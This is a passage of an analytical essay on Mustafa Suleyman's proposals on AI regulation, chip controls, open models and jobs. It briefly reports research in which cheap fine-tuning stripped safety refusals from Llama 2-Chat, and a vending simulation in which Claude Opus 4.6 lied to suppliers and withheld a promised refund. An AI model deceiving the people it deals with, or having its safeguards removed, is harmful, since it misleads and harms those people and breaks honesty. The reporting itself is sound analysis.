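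Suleyman saw chips as the best hope of creating that scarcity, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and Nvidia made nearly all of the good ones. He called them a choke point, a place in the supply chain where governments can restrict access. He told the Financial Times that the United States should sell Nvidia chips only to buyers who accept at least the voluntary commitments. *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint'* (Gordon, 2023) reports that he thought this would let Washington "impose itself on all other actors". Reuters, in TechCentral, described the aim as minimum global standards.

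The proposal would have given the commitments some force, since a company that broke them could lose its chip supply. But a chip seller doesn't see what its buyers go on to train, and Suleyman himself said the commitments amounted to self-reporting. The rule would also have placed little burden on his own company, Inflection, which had already signed the commitments and had Nvidia as an investor.

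He also recognized that choke points become less effective as computing gets cheaper. When he said that Inflection's supercomputer had cost about $1.3 billion, Bartlett joked that in a couple of years it would be the price of an iPhone. Suleyman replied, "That's the problem. Everyone's going to have it."

Suleyman took two positions on China that are hard to combine. He told Bartlett that talk of China as the new enemy could only lead to conflict, and he told the Council panel that the American chip controls of 2022 were a declaration of economic war. Yet he also called chips "a great lever" for bringing China to the table on safety. He thought the first controls had largely failed, because Nvidia's H800, which was made to comply with them, could still train models up to five times larger than the leading models of the time. He expected controls on later generations of chips to be more effective,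 because China would need at least five years to build an alternative. Toner was more cautious. She favoured restricting the machines that make chips, but worried that banning the chips themselves gave companies everywhere a reason to remove American technology from their supply chains.

The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. The Biden administration came closest to Suleyman's idea in January 2025, with a rule that attached security conditions to large purchases abroad, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. This rule closes a gap in his proposal, because companies can rent chips without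 buying them. But it restricts customers by nationality instead of by conduct, which was the test he wanted.

### Taxes, rival countries and a world body

The book also calls for higher taxes on AI companies, partly to pay for retraining. Suleyman told Bartlett that taxing a thing slows it down, "and that's what you're looking for". Bartlett said he would move his company to Dubai or Portugal. Suleyman thought most companies would stay for about ten years because the best engineers live in a few big cities, which was why he had moved from London to Silicon Valley. After those ten years, he conceded, Bartlett was "totally right", and a tax would work only if countries coordinated.

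Bartlett doubted they would. He imagined himself as Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, facing an election within two years and an AI industry that might be worth $15 trillion. In that position, he said, he would claim to care about safety while doing everything he could to win the money for Britain. Suleyman did not dispute this. He said nobody in politics was responsible for the next twenty years, and that "short termism is everywhere".

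He proposed a new international institution, a "global technology stability function" that could slow a technology down when necessary and keep the peace between rival countries and companies. He likened it to the UN Security Council combined with the World Trade Organization. The comparison is discouraging, since any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, and the countries leading in AI are among them. His timetable was also a problem, because he thought people had to invent this body within the next 20 years but had said earlier in the conversation that AI could get out of control in five or ten.

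### Who writes the rules and who checks

An industry that asks for regulation may be hoping to write it. On the Council panel, Bremmer said that officials in Washington ask the companies what to do and then tell them to do more of it. He wasn't comfortable with this, but thought AI was moving too fast for governments to act alone. Suleyman's proposals are open to the same suspicion, because rules that small companies can't afford to follow protect large ones. He admitted to Bartlett that restricting access to computing and software would anger small developers who struggled to comply, and his advice to them was to "deal with it".

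In effect, he replied by asking for rules that the companies did not control. He told the panel he was "a big fan" of the EU's approach, which he found rigorous and well considered. He told the Financial Times that the odds of legislation in the United States were very low, and Congress still has not passed a general AI law. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. By early December, the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic.

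Suleyman sounded least sure about outside inspection. He cited Google's failed ethics board as evidence that even a weak version is hard to sustain. He told Wiblin that the board had nine independent members, who had no legal power to block a technology and saw only what the company chose to show them. Setting it up took two years. In his telling, three members resigned over Kay Coles James's views, and then she stepped down as well. In fact, Google had announced eight members, and only one publicly withdrew before the company dissolved the board. Suleyman concluded that people have to learn to sit down with those they fundamentally disagree with. Wiblin was more pessimistic, arguing that a board that represented the whole world would include many people whose views Google's staff would find more offensive than James's.

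When asked for a realistic next step, Suleyman said, "I'm really stuck." He liked the idea of academics testing models, but he thought a young researcher might soon take what they had learned to a competitor. He had discussed an alternative with Jen Easterly, who ran the US cybersecurity agency, in which companies would hire professional security testers. These testers already have clearances and a commercial reason to keep secrets, and they could still state publicly whether a company met a standard. But like financial auditors, they would also have a commercial reason to please the companies that hired them, and Suleyman did not say how to prevent that.

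### Open models

Suleyman's most unpopular proposal was to stop releasing the weights of every new frontier model. He had attacked what he called "naive open source", and told Wiblin that he "took a lot of heat" for it. He said he meant future models, and defended Meta's release of Llama 2, saying that it was good that such models were available and that letting the public play with them was the easiest way to persuade people that AI safety mattered.

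Wiblin worried that if companies got used to publishing everything, they would find it hard to stop once a model could really help someone design a biological weapon, so he said restrictions should begin early. Suleyman agreed completely, but acknowledged that as the head of a well-funded company with a closed model, he had "a bit of a total conflict of interest". He said he hoped other people would make the argument too. Wiblin, who doesn't run an AI company, said he thought Suleyman was right.

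Suleyman's argument was incomplete, though his conflict of interest doesn't make it wrong. He never said at what size or capability publication should stop, or who would enforce the limit. Somebody had told him that limiting publication was like trying to stop the rain by catching it in your hands. He called that "a very good rebuttal" and said only that people needed to have the conversation.

Suleyman was too confident about safeguards on downloadable models. When Wiblin said it was trivial to strip out the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, Suleyman replied that it was "pretty hard" and took significant expertise, and Wiblin backed down. Wiblin had been closer to the truth. The next month Simon Lermen and colleagues, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed most of the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model with a single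 graphics chip and less than $200. Suleyman's other suggestion, to leave dangerous material out of the training data, is more promising, because it's hard to get dangerous information out of a model that never learned it.

His forecast about open models failed too. He was "pretty confident" they would stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years, until September 2028. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched a reasoning model OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. By late 2026 the best downloadable models, again Chinese, were some months behind the leaders. There was already a hint of this in 2023, when he told the Council panel that Chinese companies had models just below the level of GPT-4, which was then six months old.

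How quickly open models catch up affects everything else he proposed. If they took two or three years, a regulator could study a dangerous new capability in a handful of companies and write rules before anyone could download an equivalent, but if they take only a few months, the rules have to be ready before the capability appears. The faster spread strengthens his case for limits on publication but also makes them harder to enforce, since a limit that binds only American companies would not apply to the best open models.

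### What he has said since

Suleyman still favours regulation, but he now presents it differently. Gao (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*, reports his view that people shouldn't automatically treat regulation as bad. In a CNN interview that September, he also said that the United States should not use China as an excuse to neglect its own safety work. A Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：不应以中国AI进展为由反对监管* (2026), contrasts this with Trump's recent promise never to hold the industry back. Suleyman added that regulation sets shared standards and need not slow companies down, whereas his 2023 tax proposal was meant to slow them down.

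Suleyman's use of "containment" has also changed. On the book tour, he mostly meant limiting how many people could get hold of powerful AI. In an essay on his "humanist superintelligence", he says that Microsoft is working towards a superintelligence that is "contained, value-aligned". There, the word describes how a company designs its own system, which the company can promise without any new law.

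But he has become blunter about when to stop. He told Axios on 30 November 2026 that "if we can't align it we should not build it" and that developers "should stop entirely" in that case, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). He had given Bartlett much the same rule in 2023. Applying it requires someone, preferably not the model's maker, to judge whether the model is under control. In September 2026 he had called on the leading companies to disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties", according to Herrera's *Microsoft AI chief* (2026). Anthropic had just promised to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees. Suleyman said that companies had floated this idea for years, but still had to find a neutral third party and agree on what the evaluators would do and when they would start.

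## What he said about jobs, income and abundance

The Modern Turing Test, which Suleyman proposed in 2023, measures whether an AI can make money, although he also wanted outsiders to test AI models for danger. The AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million within a few months by running an online business. Suleyman wanted to judge machines by what they could do, whereas Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, was whether a machine could pass for a human in typed conversation.

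### The test and its deadline

He went through the steps with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. The AI would think up a product people might want, write the messages to get it made, negotiate the price and find a drop shipper, a supplier that sends goods straight to the customer. He thought an AI might be able to do each of these steps alone. With "minor human oversight", such as a person to register the company and manage the bank account, he considered success plausible within two years, by about September 2025.

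To grow tenfold in two months, a business has to more than triple its money each month. Hardly any human managers achieve this, so an AI could fail the test and still do the work of many employees. An AI could also pass by luck. If it staked the whole sum on a fair bet at nine to one, it would pass one time in ten and earn nothing on average. A pass would be much stronger evidence of ability if it came from repeated runs with rules against gambling and fraud, but Suleyman gave Wiblin no such rules.

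His forecast has changed since then. At Davos in January 2024 he said AI would be able to run a business within five years, according to Business Insider. This was not clearly a delay, because he was predicting that the ability would by then be cheap and widely available, perhaps even in open-source models. His later forecast was a clearer delay. *Moonshots EP 216*, a summary of a podcast interview from December 2025, reports that he expected agents to pass the test within two years, about the same wait he had predicted 27 months earlier. TeamDay's *Mustafa Suleyman* gives the same date, 2027.

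He also told the podcast that science would be harder for AI than business, because companies have plenty of records to train on and people to correct mistakes, while a discovery requires new knowledge. His claim looks doubtful for mathematics, where AI had solved several famous open problems by late 2026.

### AI agents as shopkeepers

Experiments with real and simulated shops give some idea of how capable AI agents were when he renewed the forecast. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people filled the shelves. It started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff who argued for them. That December, Anthropic reported that newer models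 with better tools had mostly stopped losing money.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in February 2026, which is about sixteen times the starting sum and a higher ratio than Suleyman asked for. But the simulation covered a year instead of a few months, the customers and suppliers were software, and finding enough buyers to earn $900,000 is a much bigger job than filling one machine.

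Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.6 had lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never sent. A test scored only on profit would reward this behavior. Models have improved a good deal since February, so one could pass by the end of 2027, but passing honestly would be harder.

### Cheap goods instead of a monthly cheque

In *AI is becoming more dangerous*, Suleyman gave "we've always created new jobs" as an example of the wishful thinking he called pessimism aversion. He didn't explain to Steven Bartlett why the pattern might end. He came closer at Davos, where, according to *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a 'fundamentally labor replacing' tool* (Daniel, 2024), he said that AI makes existing work more efficient, often by replacing the people who do it, but also makes new kinds of work possible. He called the long-term balance between the two "an open question".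 So he was criticizing people's certainty that new jobs would appear, without claiming to know that they wouldn't.

He was much more confident about prices. He told Bartlett that if AI helped solve battery storage, people could store almost unlimited energy from the sun, and energy would be cheap or even free in 20 or 30 years. Since producing anything takes energy, he expected everything to become "radically cheaper" within 30 to 50 years. Farmers would grow food with desalinated water, and transport, medicines and health care would cost less. He called the result "radical abundance".

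Cheap energy alone wouldn't have such a large effect. Americans spend roughly 6% of national income on energy, so making it free would directly cut the cost of everything else by only about that much. The cost of energy-intensive products such as desalinated water and fertiliser would fall further. But wages are a much larger cost, and goods would become radically cheaper mainly if machines did the work people now do. The abundance he hoped for therefore depends partly on the job losses he worried about. It also wouldn't cover everything people need. Housing takes about a third of the average American household's spending, and much of its price in big cities is the price of land, which AI can't make.

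When Bartlett raised universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone whether or not they work, Suleyman said he had long supported it but didn't think it would "quite take that form", meaning a monthly cheque. He expected basic goods to become so cheap that people would depend less on income. With free energy and adapted seeds, he said, people could grow their own food in a desert and live for long periods without much contact with the centre. He said he found this libertarian vision interesting but wasn't a great advocate of it.

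The desert example fits badly with his worries about the nation-state, because people who can live without the state have less reason to pay taxes to it. He told Bartlett that this independence was what "proliferation of power" meant. A minute later he described failure as the same spread of power, but to people with bad intentions.

### Struggle and purpose

Suleyman said many people don't want to work, and that AI could free them from "the shackles of work" unless they chose to keep working. Bartlett asked what he would do with his day, and whether people need meaning and some kind of voluntary struggle. Bartlett was wary because he thought everything that seems wonderful has unintended consequences. Suleyman accepted that there would be some, but compared the problem to obesity, which exists because rich countries have plenty of food, and said, "I'll take that problem." He thought people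 would find new quests, and that the problem was easier to solve than containment.

He may be right about that comparison, but he treated the objection too lightly. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), the economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German workers over several years and found that lost income explained only a small part of men's unhappiness after losing their jobs. Generous payments or cheap food would not remove most of that unhappiness.

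A later German study, *Changing Identity* (2014) by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, gives Suleyman some support. It found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although their daily lives had hardly changed. Retired people aren't expected to work. If much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to meet that expectation, it might shrink in a society where few people had jobs. Harris lists "changing the norms of work and leisure" among the subjects he and Suleyman discussed in August 2023, along with labour disruption and the redistribution of value. But such norms change slowly, and the first people to lose their jobs would still live among neighbours who had kept theirs.

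### The years before abundance

Timing is a more serious problem for Suleyman's argument. He thought an AI might run most of an online business by 2025, but didn't expect energy to be nearly free before the 2040s. Someone who lost a marketing job in between would still have to pay something like today's prices. If prices fell by the same percentage each year and reached a tenth of their present level after thirty years, they would still be at about 68% of that level after five, and someone with no wage still couldn't pay the bills.

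For those years he proposed retraining, paid for by the same tax on AI companies that he wanted to use to slow the technology. The two purposes conflict somewhat, because a tax that slows the industry also raises less money from it. Retraining also helps only if there are jobs to train for, and he had just warned people not to assume there would be.

His debate with Yuval Noah Harari also covered job disruption and its effects around the world. The topic takes up about five minutes of Harari's film of the event, made with The Economist, according to a viewer's outline below the film. Another viewer, who had worked in computing and financial technology for twenty years, thought only Harari took the economic fallout seriously. Suleyman did take it seriously in other interviews, but he usually placed the worst of it far in the future. Imagining life in 2200, he told Bartlett he didn't think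 everybody would be working.

### His later forecasts

Suleyman's forecasts about work became much more urgent after the tour, and then much calmer.

| Date | What he said about work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will make people "smarter and more productive" | "The next couple decades" |
| November 2025 | AI will cause "significant structural disemployment" | By 2050 |
| February 2026 | AI will fully automate most professional tasks done at a computer | 12 to 18 months |
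| June 2026 | AI will automate mundane tasks but not take white-collar jobs | 18 months |
| October 2026 | He cites a forecast that AI will affect about 5% of human work | 10 years |

At Davos, a CNBC presenter asked Suleyman whether AI would replace workers in massive numbers. He answered that "over many decades" AI tools would replace labour if "left completely to the market". Gizmodo included the phrase "over many decades", but Fortune's report left it out, which made his warning sound more immediate.

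In the November 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Suleyman gave his best answer to the argument that new jobs always appear. Intelligence used to belong to workers, he said, but AI turns it into capital, which its owners can sell repeatedly. New products might then create demand for more AI instead of employees. He proposed a shorter working week or higher taxes on capital and some high incomes, with governments in charge and companies paying.

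This partly closes the gap in his 2023 argument, because a government can redistribute money long before goods become cheap. But when asked whether there would be a UBI, he said, "I think we do have it," since the tax system already redistributes income. By that definition, nearly every rich country has one. Unlike most existing benefits, a UBI goes to everyone without their having to qualify.

In February 2026, Suleyman told the Financial Times that most of the tasks lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people do at a computer would be "fully automated by an AI", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, extends this to all white-collar work. The difference between tasks and jobs matters because an accountant who no longer prepares the accounts may still have a job checking them and advising clients.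 But if AI did most of the tasks without help, employers would need far fewer accountants unless demand grew a great deal.

By June he was emphasising the milder reading. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) describes this as a reversal, and *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) describes him as the latest of several AI leaders to back away from such predictions.

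The 5% figure, even if it is now too low, is harder to reconcile with the February prediction that most office tasks will be automated by August 2027. It comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Suleyman cited it on X on 6 October, according to 新浪网's *10年内仅5%* (2026). In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI could do or help with about 20% of work, and that employers would find it profitable to use it for about 23% of that within ten years, which gives a similar figure of 4.6%. Both estimates predate agents that can work alone for hours, so the total is probably too low now.

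### The evidence on jobs

When Suleyman made the February forecast, there was little evidence of mass replacement. Angelo cited about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 that employers had linked to AI, and a study by the research group METR in which software developers took 20% longer with AI tools. That study tested tools from early 2025, which are now well out of date.

Angelo also cited a 2025 Thomson Reuters report, which found that lawyers, accountants and auditors were trying AI on particular tasks, such as document review, and becoming only slightly more productive. Suleyman's forecast included lawyers and accountants, and going from such trials to full automation in 18 months would be very fast. He may be roughly right about what the models can do but wrong about how quickly employers will hand the work over to them.

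His argument about capital is harder to test because labour's share of American income was already falling long before ChatGPT. A further fall wouldn't by itself show that AI was shifting income from wages to profits.

Counts of job cuts attributed to AI depend on the reasons employers choose to give. Microsoft laid off 15,000 workers in 2025 without citing AI as a reason, though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in a memo afterwards that the company must "reimagine our mission for a new era".

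Such counts also miss people employers never hire. An employer who expects AI to do a job next year has a reason not to fill the vacancy now. American unemployment insurance generally requires a record of recent earnings, so a graduate who can't find a first job usually gets nothing.
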